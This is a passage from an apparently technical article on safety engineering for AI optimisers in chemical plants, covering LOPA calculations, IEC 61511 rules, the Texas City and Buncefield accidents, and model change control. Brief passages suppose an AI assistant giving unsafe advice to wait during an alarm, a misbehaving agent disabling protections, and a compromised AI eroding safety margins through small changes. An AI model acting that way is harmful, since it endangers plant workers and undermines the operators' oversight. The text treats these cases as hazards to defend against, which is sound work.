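The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in Britain began with an overfilled tank. According to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, a British task group of companies and regulators then suggested LOPA as a more consistent way to decide how reliable overfill protection must be.

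Suppose the owner of the example reactor will tolerate a burst vessel no more than 10⁻⁵ times a year, or ten times per million years of operation. The temperature loop fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the SIS and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ a year

That is one accident per million years, a tenth of the target.

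Now the owner connects an AI that causes two excursions a year, meaning decisions that would take the tank to 170 °C if nothing stopped them. These add 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, or 20 per million years. The total is 21, so the plant misses its target by a factor of two. An independent safeguard with a PFD of 0.1 cuts the AI's share from 20 to 2.

| Accidents per million years | From loop failures | From the AI | Total | Target of 10 |
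|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0 | 1 | Met |
| AI without a safeguard | 1 | 20 | 21 | Missed |
| AI with an independent safeguard | 1 | 2 | 3 | Met |
| AI with a safeguard, but only the safeguard or the alarm counts | 1 | 20 | 21 | Missed |

The safeguard leaves the first column unchanged, because a limit on the AI's requests does nothing when the cooling valve sticks.

Loop failures account for one of the ten tolerable accidents, leaving nine for the AI. The owner can therefore accept 0.9 excursions a year without a safeguard, or 9 a year with a safeguard. The figure of two a year is invented, and none of the published accounts of AI in plants gives a real one.

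### The limits in IEC 61511

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 expanded the requirements for a BPCS that serves as a protection layer. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a contributor to the American committee on the subject since 1994, goes through them clause by clause in a podcast.

The first limit is a factor of ten, which corresponds to a PFD of 0.1. The standard's first edition (IEC, 2003) set almost the same limit, a factor below ten, and required any BPCS credited with more to meet the standard's full requirements for safety systems. The factor-of-ten limit applies even to a clamp that has worked perfectly for a decade.

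The second limit, new in 2016, caps how many BPCS layers may count against one event. Two may count, unless a BPCS failure caused the event, in which case only one may. Marszal's example is a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The BPCS might cut the fuel to a minimum flame, and it might also sound an alarm so that an operator steps in. The plant can count both layers if a failed pump stopped the flow. If the BPCS's own flow loop failed, the plant can count only one, and probably not the fuel cut, because that relies on the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

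The third limit concerns the BPCS as a cause of accidents. A company may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is about one failure in 11 years. The reactor's figure of 0.1 a year is therefore close to the lowest allowed.

In another episode, Kenexis calls this figure pessimistic because it implies about ten dangerous failures a year in a small plant with 100 loops, more than most plants see. Marszal defends the rule anyway, for two reasons. First, staff often alter control loops or switch them to manual without a formal review, so human error adds to the hardware failures. Second, 10⁻⁵ an hour is the threshold for SIL 1 in a function that acts continuously, so anyone who claims a lower failure rate is claiming that the loop is a safety system, and should design and test it as one.

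If the AI is part of the BPCS, the rule does not allow its owner to assume fewer than about 0.09 excursions a year, however good the model is. But the rule gives no reason to think that an AI does as well as that. Whether the reactor needs a safeguard depends mostly on the AI's actual excursion rate, which the owner has to measure. At 0.1 excursions a year, the AI would add only one accident per million years and the reactor would meet its target without any safeguard, but at two a year the reactor would need one.

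### Whether the AI is part of the control system

The reactor's clamp and its high alarm both run in the BPCS, so the number of layers that count depends on how the owner classifies the AI. If the AI is classified as part of the BPCS, its bad request is a BPCS failure, so only one of them may count and the total goes back to 21. If the AI is classified as a separate cause, both may count and the total is 3.

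IEC's definition of the BPCS favours treating a cloud optimiser as separate, because the optimiser is one of the "other programmable systems" that send signals to the BPCS. The case for separation is weaker when a model runs inside the plant's controller. Owners have an interest in the answer that gives them more credit, so an assessor should check what the AI and the control system share rather than rely on the supplier's names for them.

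HSE takes a stricter approach, treating a control system failure as part of the sequence that starts the hazard rather than as a failed protection layer. The owner could then cite the clamp to justify assuming 0.2 excursions a year instead of two, if the records support it. The product is the same, but the clamp can't be counted again as a protection layer.

The owner can avoid the argument by giving the high alarm its own thermometer and a separate panel outside the BPCS. The clamp is then the only BPCS layer, and the total is 3 however the owner classifies the AI.

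### Earning the factor of ten

A control layer can claim to reduce risk by at most a factor of ten, and it has to qualify for that maximum. The usual tests, listed by Kenexis, are applied here to the 155 °C clamp.

| Test | What it means for the clamp |
|---|---|
| Specific | It must stop the particular event in the calculation |
| Independent | It must work whatever caused the event, and even if the other layers have failed |
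| Reliable | It must fail no more than one time in ten |
| Testable and auditable | Staff must be able to test it and show the results |
| Secure | Nobody can change or bypass it without permission |
| Under management of change | Raising it to 160 °C needs a formal review |

Suppose that of the AI's two excursions a year, 1.4 are requests above 155 °C and 0.6 are requests for 154 °C when scale has built up in the jacket. The clamp stops the high requests but can't stop the others, so under the first test the two kinds count as separate events in LOPA. The high requests lead to 1.4 accidents per million years and the others to 6. Loop failures bring the total to 8.4, only just within the target. A predictive filter might qualify for credit against both kinds of request, but only if its model includes the scale.

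A clamp also fails for different reasons than a valve. It compares two numbers, and that step hardly ever goes wrong. More often, someone has switched the clamp off or entered the wrong limit. A PFD of 0.1 allows it to be out of service for 36 days a year. An engineer who bypasses it for five weeks while tuning a new model uses up nearly all of that, probably when bad requests are most likely.

No consensus standard covered the upkeep of such layers until late 2025, when ISA published ANSI/ISA-84.91.03 for instrumented layers outside the SIS that provide a risk reduction of ten or less. According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, companies that follow the standard identify these layers, control changes to them, manage bypasses, test the layers and keep records. Compliance is voluntary, though one of the committee's chairs expects investigators to use the standard as a benchmark after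 accidents. Another chair, Angela Summers, has worked on cases in which the failed function was an ordinary interlock that someone had bypassed or neglected.

British inspectors already look for much the same things. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* tells them to expect a clear specification, periodic tests for hidden faults, controlled access to the software, and independence between control and safety functions wherever reasonably practicable.

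Keeping the credit therefore takes a lot of work, so an owner may reasonably decide to install the clamp but claim no risk reduction for it if the alarm, the SIS and the relief valve already meet the target. If the clamp's action prevents a hazardous event, HSE still expects the owner to take the same care of it as if it were credited.

### More demands and a different measure

HSE says that even a control system with no safety role should not fail in ways that put more demands on the protection than its designers anticipated, and that the control system should prevent or verify operator commands that might cause a demand. A check on AI requests does the same job for a different source of commands. In guidance that predates modern AI, HSE regards a learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

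The specification of each safety function should show what the designers anticipated, because IEC requires it to state the assumed sources of demand and how often they occur. In an older plant, those sources might include a failed loop and a failed pump but not an optimiser, so connecting one would make the specification out of date even if nobody changes the SIS.

The reactor's SIS has to act only when the operator fails to deal with the alarm. Without the AI, this happens 0.01 times a year (0.1 × 0.1). It happens 0.21 times a year with two AI excursions a year, and 2.01 times with 20.

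The last figure matters because a function that acts more than about once a year is in high-demand mode, where engineers grade it differently. In low-demand mode, the danger is a hidden fault that waits for the next demand. If such faults arise at a rate λ and staff test the function at intervals of T, the function is broken for half an interval on average after each fault, so

average PFD ≈ λ · T / 2

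With λ at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test once a year (every 8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.009, which is within SIL 2.

If demands arrive more often than tests, a demand will usually expose the fault before a test does. Testing then prevents few accidents, and the SIS fails to stop an excursion about as often as it develops a fault. The standard therefore grades a high-demand function by its dangerous failures per hour. SIL 2 requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ and SIL 1 fewer than 10⁻⁵, so the same trip, at 2 × 10⁻⁶, is only SIL 1 when demand is high.

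A safeguard that stops nine in ten of the 20 excursions brings the demands back down to 0.21 a year, so the trip keeps its grade. This may be the strongest argument for control-layer safeguards, since it holds even if the owner takes no credit for them as protection layers. The owner still has to keep checking that the demand rate is actually lower.

Two excursions a year can also mean testing the trip more often. As a rule of thumb, HSE wants the time between tests of a low-demand system to be about a tenth of the time between demands. At 0.21 demands a year, that means a test about every six months instead of every year.

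### What the layers share

Multiplying PFDs is valid only if the layers fail independently. In the earlier example, control and protection shared a thermometer, and both failed when it stuck. Kenexis cites the 2016 edition's longer list of things that BPCS layers may share, including processors, input and output modules, networks, program databases, engineering tools, operator screens and bypass tools.

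Some shared causes of failure are easy to miss. Two pressure sensors with separate connections to a pipe can both clog, because the same dirty fluid flows past them. A backup controller doesn't count as a second layer, because it usually has the same firmware as the first and takes over only if the system detects that the first has failed. Marszal's rule of thumb is that two BPCS layers should share only the central processor. His fault-tree analyses, which trace how combinations of faults lead to an accident, found that two such layers can reach a combined risk reduction factor of 100. A third cannot raise the total to 1,000, because the shared processor becomes the weak point.

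The effect of a shared fault depends greatly on which layers it disables. Suppose a mistake with an engineering tool switches off the clamp and the alarm together for nine hours a year, or 0.1% of the time. If excursions come at random, this adds

2 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year

or 0.2 accidents per million years, which hardly matters. If the same mistake also disables the SIS, only the relief valve is left:

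2 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year

Nine hours of overlap leads to 20 accidents per million years, twice the target. Keeping the SIS separate from everything the AI can reach therefore reduces risk far more than perfecting the separation between the clamp and the alarm.

The reactor also has a relief valve, which reduces risk by a factor of 100 without any software. If relief were impossible, the instrumented layers would have to reduce the AI's two excursions a year by a factor of more than 200,000. Kenexis points out that the 2016 edition has special provisions for cases where the SIS and BPCS layers together must reduce risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. At that level, engineers need to calculate the effect of shared faults rather than rely on a rough judgement that the layers are "independent enough".

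AI adds a common cause of failure that older lists don't mention. Suppose the operator hears the alarm at 163 °C and asks an AI assistant what to do. If the assistant uses the same model and data as the optimiser that caused the excursion, it may advise waiting. The operator is then no longer an independent layer. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 43% of people were misled. If the same share of operators followed the advice to wait, the reactor's total with a safeguard would rise from 3 to 9.6 accidents per million years. The instructions for a safety-critical alarm should therefore tell the operator what to do without consulting the AI.

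An account that can write set points should not be able to edit the clamp, silence the alarm or open the workstation that programs the SIS. If one password does all of this, an intruder or a misbehaving agent can cause an excursion and remove the protection against it.

### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malware that investigators later named Triton. The attack did not involve AI. The plant had a dedicated safety system with its own controllers, but the attackers got into a workstation that engineers used to program those controllers. Some of the controllers then detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led investigators to discover the intrusion.

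The controllers were separate enough from the BPCS that a failed control loop could not disable them, but someone who had worked through the plant's networks to the engineering tools could still reach them.

LOPA cannot distinguish between these two kinds of separation. A PFD of 0.01 accounts only for accidental faults, but an intruder who can reprogram the trip can make it fail every time. For this reason, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, published before the attack, requires a separate security risk assessment of the SIS. The relief valve still protects the reactor in such an attack because it works by a spring and has no software to reprogram.

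Koelemij (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, arguing that no AI or optimisation system should have permission to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. This doesn't limit an optimiser, which can do all its work through set points, but it does restrict suppliers who also want an AI agent to help maintain the safety system. They could let the agent read copies of the configuration and have people make the changes on an isolated machine.

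### Does AI raise or lower demands?

Critics of closed-loop AI expect it to put more demands on the safety system. Koelemij argues that risk comes more from an AI's authority than from its capability, and that a faulty or compromised AI could reduce a plant's margins through a series of small changes, each of which looks reasonable. An optimiser may also reduce margins while working as intended. If yield rises with temperature, it will raise the reactor from 150 °C to 154 °C, and a disturbance that used to peak at 160 °C may now set off the alarm.

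Supporters reply that the safeguards will more than make up for this, and that AI also removes some human errors. Their best evidence is the long clean record of the ENEOS Materials column, but that record doesn't include a count of demands on the safety system. Koelemij, for his part, offers an argument but no data.

The two sides may also be comparing different things. Suppose operators who enter set points by hand cause one excursion every two years, and the clamp stops nine in ten bad set points, whatever their source.

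| Arrangement | Excursions a year after the clamp |
|---|---|
| Operators, no clamp | 0.5 |
| AI, no clamp | 2 |
| AI with the clamp | 0.2 |
| Operators with the clamp | 0.05 |

If an owner installs the AI and the clamp on the same day, excursions will fall from 0.5 to 0.2 a year. The clamp causes the entire reduction, though the owner may credit the AI. With the same clamp, the operators would have had a quarter as many excursions as the AI. Installing the clamp several months before the AI would separate the two effects at no extra cost.

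Much of the evidence needed to settle the question should already exist in plant records. The application guide to IEC 61511 includes sample logs of SIS trips and device failures. A plant can compare its logged trips with the demand rate in its safety specification, separately for hours under AI control and hours under conventional control. But at 0.21 demands a year, the reactor's SIS would act only about once in five years, so detecting a difference from one plant's trips would take decades.

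Earlier records respond much faster:

- **Blocked requests.** From the clamp's log, the plant should count only requests that would have led to a trip, such as one for 175 °C but probably not one for 156 °C.
- **High alarms.** These include excursions that the clamp can't stop, such as 154 °C with a scaled jacket. The log should also show whether the operator responded correctly.
- **Time near the limit.** The share of hours above, say, 153 °C would reveal a gradual loss of margin before it causes any alarm.
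- **Bypasses.** The hours when someone had switched off the clamp or the alarm show whether either deserves its PFD of 0.1.

To show with 95% confidence that excursions happen less than r times a year, a plant needs about 3/r years without one. The reactor can tolerate 0.9 excursions a year without a safeguard, so the plant would need three years and four months without an excursion. An independent safeguard raises the tolerable rate to nine a year and shortens the period to four months. The clamp also makes this trial period safer, because the plant can count the AI's worst requests without carrying them out.

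## Whether the safe limits can be written down and measured

Every safeguard in the control layer needs a correct safe operating envelope, the set of conditions within which the plant can run without damage or danger, and an accurate measurement of where the plant is within that envelope. The reactor's clamp can pass every test for its factor of ten and still fail to protect the tank if 155 °C is the wrong limit, or if the tank is hotter than its thermometer indicates. Two accidents in 2005, neither involving AI, show how a plant can lack both a correct envelope and an accurate measurement.

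### Where the limits come from

Many limits start with design data, such as the pressure a vessel can withstand or the heat a jacket can remove. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, requires plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to record safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure, flow and composition. Under its *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, plants must also record the consequences of going outside those limits.

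A HAZOP study turns design data into operating limits. A team takes one section of the plant at a time and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with flow, temperature and other quantities. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. On the example reactor, "more temperature" might lead the team to identify a decomposition reaction at 185 °C. The trip at 170 °C then leaves a margin in case the tank keeps heating after the feed closes, and the alarm at 163 °C gives the operator time to act before the trip. OSHA requires plants to update this analysis at least every five years.

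Other limits protect the equipment from slow damage. Davis's *Implementing an ‘Integrity Operating Window’ Program* describes how engineers list the ways each vessel or pipe could corrode or crack, then set limits on the process conditions that cause the damage. The American Petroleum Institute (API) sorts these limits into three types, and Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) gives typical time scales for each.

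| Type of limit | Time for damage to develop | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hours to days | The operator corrects the process at once |
| Standard | Weeks to months | Operators and specialists correct it within a set time |
| Informational | Long term | Specialists review their inspection plans |

A clamp suits critical limits. A standard limit combines a value with a duration, so the control layer also needs a timer. The 155 °C clamp would let an optimiser hold the reactor at 154 °C for a year, even if the vessel could withstand that temperature for only a month. An optimiser routinely changes the process, and Davis warns that a slight rise in temperature can greatly speed up corrosion and that the staff who look after the equipment don't always hear about process changes.

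### Start-up, shutdown and a new product

The 145 to 155 °C band makes no sense while the reactor is warming up from 20 °C. OSHA requires written procedures for each phase of operation, including start-up, temporary operation and emergency shutdown. A safeguard needs matching sets of limits, as in this invented example:

| Phase | Permitted set point | Additional limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 20 to 155 °C | No feed below 130 °C, and heating of at most 1 °C a minute |
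| Product A | 145 to 155 °C | Cooling must exceed the heat released |
| Product B, which decomposes at 150 °C | 125 to 135 °C | Trip at 140 °C |
| Shutdown | Falling to 20 °C | Stirring and cooling continue until the reactant is used up |

The ban on cold feed prevents a build-up of unreacted material. Product B also needs a lower trip temperature, because the trip at 170 °C would act 20 degrees too late. Changing the product therefore means changing the SIS as well as the clamp.

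The AI should not be able to choose the phase. If it could declare a start-up during normal production, it could remove the lower limit of 145 °C. The control system could instead require an operator to select the phase, and it could check the choice against valve positions and temperatures.

The fallback also depends on the phase. In PERA's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, the engineer Gary Rathwell describes a high-pressure polyethylene reactor from around 1980. If its computer control had failed, operators could not have adjusted the pressure fast enough, but a simple "kill switch" would probably have destroyed the compressor house and killed everyone inside. The engineers instead programmed sequences that detected what state the plant was in, then ramped it down, held it or resumed circulation.

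### Values that are safe only separately

High feed and low cooling can each be acceptable alone but dangerous together, as the request checks showed. The time available to respond also matters. Suppose a larger reactor has the same temperature limits, and its contents need 25 MJ to warm by 1 °C.

| | Normal coolant flow removes 1.5 MW | Low coolant flow removes 1.0 MW |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal feed releases 0.9 MW** | Safe | Safe |
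| **High feed releases 1.2 MW** | Safe | Temperature rises |

In the bottom right-hand case, 0.2 MW stays in the tank:

0.2 MW ÷ 25 MJ per °C = 0.008 °C per second ≈ 0.48 °C per minute

At that rate, the tank takes about 31 minutes to heat from 155 °C to the 170 °C trip, and nearly 15 of those minutes are between the alarm and the trip.

The real rise would be faster because the reaction speeds up as the tank warms. With the activation energy and jacket temperature used earlier, and plenty of unreacted material in the tank, the whole climb takes about 11 minutes, with only about three of those after the alarm.

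Separate limits on feed and coolant cannot describe this envelope well. To exclude the dangerous combination of high feed and low coolant, they would have to rule out one of the two entirely, even though high feed is safe with enough coolant and low coolant is safe when feed is low enough. A joint rule like the one for the request gate, here requiring cooling capacity to exceed heat release by at least 25%, allows more production.

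The difficulty is finding all the combinations of process variables that need a rule. Ten variables form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a HAZOP team that considers one deviation at a time will not examine them all. A simulator can test far more combinations, but only for known hazards.

### Texas City: a reading that fell as the tower filled

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed, opened the relief valves and erupted from a vent stack. The explosion killed 15 people and injured another 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) later calculated the true level in the 170-foot tower. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares it with the reading in the control room:

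| Time | True level | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 67 feet | 8.65 feet (93%) |
| 11:50 | 98 feet | 8.4 feet (88%) |
| 12:42 | 140 feet | 8 feet (80%) |
| 13:04 | 158 feet | 7.9 feet (78%) |

The level transmitter was working. It measured the buoyancy of a submerged body, and its range was only about five feet near the bottom of the tower. It was calibrated for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water, but the hot liquid was only about 0.55 times as dense. Once the liquid covered the transmitter, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, so it fell as the tower warmed. Operators believed the reading because they expected the level to fall during heating.

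The other instruments didn't correct the mistake. A separate high-level alarm failed because of worn parts, and dirt covered the sight glass. The outlet flow meter displayed about 4,100 barrels a day even though the valve was shut.

The written limits were also incomplete and out of date. BP had set no upper limit for the level in this tower, and its document still gave a pressure limit of 70 psi two years after the company had cut the tower's rating to 40 psi. Three HAZOP studies did not identify that overfilling could send liquid through the relief valves. Another review dismissed overfilling as not credible because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. API's guide to relief systems listed 16 causes of excess pressure but omitted overfilling. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that API corrected this omission in 2014.

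### Buncefield: a reading that stopped

At 3:05 on the morning of 11 December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot stuck while the tank was filling. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on the same reading, so none sounded. A separate switch was meant to close the valves if the petrol rose higher, but it didn't work because the installers had not fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded soon after six. Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account, reports that over 40 people were injured and none died.

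At the original flow rate of 550 m³ an hour, the tank would have received about 1,400 m³, nearly a quarter of its capacity, between 3:05 and 5:37. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose to 900 m³ an hour without the knowledge of the supervisors, who had no display of the flow in that pipeline.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. According to the Joint Research Centre of the European Commission, the installed version could already compare a tank's intended and actual movement, but staff had not set this up correctly for the tank that overflowed.

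### What would have helped

If an AI had run either site, it would have received the same false readings. The table shows how different safeguards would probably have performed.

| Safeguard | Texas City | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|
| Limit or predictive filter based on the level reading | No reaction, because the reading fell | No reaction, because the reading stayed constant |
| Operator approval | Little help, because the operators trusted the reading | Little help, for the same reason |
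| Refusal to feed while the outlet is shut | Would have stopped the feed | Unsuitable, because storage tanks often fill this way |
| Comparison of flows in and out | Would have shown a large mismatch | Needed pipeline data that the control room lacked |
| Limit on filling time | Would have stopped the feed | Depended on the assumed flow rate |
| Working, independent high-level trip | Would have stopped the feed | Would have stopped the feed |

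Some of these limits need to be set with care. Operators at Texas City routinely filled the tower above the alarm level during start-up because they feared a low level would shut down the furnace. A trip at the alarm level would have interrupted many start-ups, and staff might have bypassed it. At Buncefield, a timer that assumed a flow of 550 m³ an hour would have allowed 2 hours 33 minutes to add 1,400 m³, but at 900 m³ an hour the same space fills in 1 hour 33 minutes.

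A predictive filter works better when its model is continuously checked, as described earlier. At Buncefield, this check would have shown a mismatch between the predicted rise in level and the constant gauge reading, provided the filter had data showing that petrol was still flowing in. It would then have been necessary to stop the filling as well as disconnect the AI, because conventional control relies on the same gauge.

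### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that each work as their designers specified, so reliable components are not enough to make a system safe.

Kletz describes a case in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. Its programmers had programmed it to leave everything unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault occurred. Just after it had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It held the cooling at its low initial rate, as instructed, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents through the relief valve. Many AI safeguards also hold the last value when something goes wrong. Windup, in which an optimiser keeps raising a request that the clamp has already cut, is a similar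 problem but involves no broken part.

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, identify when it would be unsafe.
4. Find out how the unsafe command could come about, or why a safe one might not take effect.

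For an AI supervisor on the larger reactor, the drawing would include the AI, the clamp, the BPCS, the operator and the process. Step 3 considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The AI does not reduce the feed when coolant flow falls |
| Given in the wrong conditions | The AI raises the feed while coolant flow is low |
| Wrong time or order | The AI raises the feed before it raises the cooling |
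| Wrong duration | The AI keeps increasing the feed after the cooling valve is fully open |

In step 4, the team might find that the AI could raise the feed because its coolant reading is ten minutes old, or because it has no signal showing that an operator has switched the cooling valve to manual. Each finding becomes a requirement. For example, the control layer could refuse more feed unless the coolant reading is less than ten seconds old and the valve is in automatic.

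STPA therefore gives engineers better rules for the control layer, and it covers missing commands, which a clamp cannot detect. But it does not provide the frequencies needed for a layer of protection analysis, and its results depend on what the team thinks of. The team also cannot inspect a neural network to see what it has inferred about the plant. They can only identify which false inferences would be dangerous and block the resulting commands.

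The Texas City accident supports part of Leveson's argument. When the operators opened the outlet, the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The contents expanded and overflowed, even though the amount in the tower had started to fall. A sensible correction contributed to the release because of how the equipment was connected. But the accident also involved a worn alarm and a dirty sight glass, which ordinary maintenance could have fixed.

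### Margins and second measurements

Engineers who rely on limits reply that they don't have to foresee every interaction if the plant stays well away from danger. If the reactor's cooling capacity is 25% above the heat release, it can lose a fifth of that capacity for any reason before the tank starts to warm. But a margin helps only while it is larger than the measurement error, which reached 150 feet at Texas City.

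A second measurement can reveal such an error, particularly if it works on a different principle. The CSB suggests measuring the pressure at the bottom of a tower. If the liquid is 0.6 times as dense as water, a depth of 158 feet adds about 41 psi at the base, while 8 feet adds only 2 psi. The second instrument also needs maintenance. In December 2005, BP overfilled another tower at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, after a new level transmitter failed. Pressure indicators that could have revealed the problem were not working either.

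Neve suggests that a modern AI model comparing flows and levels could have prevented the Texas City disaster at minimal cost. Subtracting the outflow from the inflow might have been enough. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower and the faulty meter showed 4,100 leaving, so even by that reading the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

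### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can also program a detector to disconnect the AI when the plant's readings no longer fit together as they usually do. One common method, principal component analysis, learns from normal operation which measurements rise and fall together. It then calculates how far the current readings depart from that pattern:

Q = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a measurement, scaled by its normal variation, and x̂ᵢ is the value that fits the pattern. Suppose the example reactor's cooling valve is usually 50% open at the current feed rate and varies by about 5 points. If scale in the jacket has pushed it to 80%, the valve alone adds (30/5)² = 36 to Q, compared with about 1 on a normal day. The temperature and the valve position may both still be within their own limits.

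Researchers often test these detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel of Eastman published in 1993. The standard method reliably detects large faults, such as the loss of a feed. But for three of the 21 faults in the usual test set, it raises alarms hardly more often than in normal operation. One is a sticking valve on a condenser's cooling water. The control loops compensate for these three faults, so the measurements barely change. A network could learn to recognise these faults from labelled examples, but the faults would then no longer be unfamiliar to it.

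False alarms are a problem here, as they are for the flame camera. A detector that checks the plant once a minute and gives a false alarm on 1% of checks raises about 14 a day. But returning to conventional control costs much less than a shutdown, so a detector that only disconnects the AI can be more sensitive than one that shuts down the plant.

The detector also learns whatever the plant has been doing. In the five years before its final start-up, the Texas City tower was started up 19 times. Most of those start-ups departed from the written procedure, many had excessive temperatures, and high liquid levels were common. A detector trained on those records might have treated much of the final start-up as normal. At Buncefield, the training data could have included a dozen stuck readings. Engineers would have to remove such episodes before training, and they would need correct written limits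 and a second measurement to recognise them.

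## Who must show that the safeguards are enough, and what happens when the model changes

After BP cut the pressure rating of its Texas City tower, the old limit stayed in the company's documents for two years. Management of change, the review of changes to a plant, exists to prevent such mistakes. AI makes that review harder because a supplier may alter a model every month without visiting the site. Existing law requires the plant's owner to provide most of the proof that a change is safe. People disagree about whether an owner can do this for a model that another company trains, and whether AI therefore needs its own rules.

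### What counts as a change

OSHA's process safety rule covers changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before any change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last, who must authorise it, and whether the operating procedures need to change. The employer must also train affected staff before the changed part of the process starts up. If the change makes the recorded safety information out of date, the employer must update that information and carry out a safety review before start-up.

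The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A new pump with the same flow, pressure and materials qualifies. Whether a retrained model qualifies depends on what the owner wrote in the specification.

IEC 61511 has a separate procedure for modifying an SIS. Engineers must analyse whether and how the change could affect functional safety. If it could, they return to the earliest stage of the safety work it affects, which may be the hazard analysis, and work forward from there. An optimiser in the control layer is outside the SIS, so this procedure doesn't apply to it directly. But a new model in the optimiser can still make the demand rate assumed in the trip's specification wrong.

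The table shows how both sets of rules apply to four events on the example reactor. The last two columns give recommendations, some of which go further than the rules.

| Event | US rule | IEC 61511 | New hazard review? | Retest the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the optimiser | A change, unless the new model meets the specification | Check the assumed demand rate | Only if its behaviour, inputs or authority change | Yes, briefly |
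| The supplier updates the model without notice | The same, but the owner has no chance to review it first | The same | Yes, unless the owner can establish what changed | Yes, before reconnecting the AI |
| An engineer raises the clamp from 155 to 158 °C | A change | Check the assumed demand rate and any credit for the clamp | Yes | Yes, at the new value |
| An engineer switches the clamp off for two days | A temporary change | The SIS bypass rules are a good model | Not if the AI is disconnected | Yes, after switching it back on |

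If the specification requires only that the optimiser send set points between 145 and 155 °C, a retrained model that runs the tank at 154 °C, where the old one chose 150 °C, is arguably a replacement in kind. The specification should also set limits on the model's behaviour, such as at most two blocked requests a month and at most 5% of hours above 153 °C. Engineers can run recorded plant data through the new model to see what it would have requested, and use a simulator to see how the reactor would have responded. If the results stay within the specification, a short review is enough.

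The new AI model may send its requests or heartbeat in a different format, even though the clamp hasn't changed. Repeating the false-request and heartbeat tests would check both in a few minutes. A predictive filter needs a longer test if its plant model has changed too.

After each retraining, the owner must also start collecting evidence again. With an independent safeguard, the reactor must run for four months without an excursion to show that the AI's excursion rate is tolerable. If the supplier retrains every three months, no version completes the trial. The owner can ask for fewer versions or combine the records of several, but combining them is valid only if the versions behave alike.

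An owner cannot review a model update beforehand if the supplier does not announce it. The contract can require notice, and the controller can refuse requests that don't carry an approved version number. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, however, that number is only as reliable as the supplier's records.

A plant can check for itself whether the model has changed by sending it the same 200 recorded situations every day and comparing the answers. If an update changes the model's response in 2% of situations, a random set of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If it changes the response in only 0.1%, the chance falls to 18%. Engineers should therefore deliberately include rare but dangerous situations, such as a scaled jacket. The method suits an optimiser that always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model's answers may vary even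 when the model hasn't changed, so engineers would have to repeat each question and look for a shift in the answers.

Raising the clamp from 155 °C to 158 °C leaves it only two degrees below the operating limit instead of five. The hazard analysis may have relied on the lower clamp, and the extra heat could speed up corrosion or exceed what a scaled jacket can remove. The change may therefore matter even if the owner argues that 160 °C is still the safe limit. Engineers should disconnect the AI before raising the clamp, because windup may have left its request above 155 °C, and the new clamp would let more of that request through.

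IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with part of its SIS bypassed only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough. If the clamp is bypassed, the simplest such measure is to disconnect the AI and return to conventional control at 150 °C. If engineers need the AI connected while they tune it, the bypass needs its own hazard review. Either way, the bypass should expire after a set time, when the controller restores the clamp or disconnects the AI.

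### Does the EU AI Act cover a chemical plant?

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These requirements include risk management, data quality and technical documentation. Most fall on the "provider", the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The Act calls the user the "deployer".

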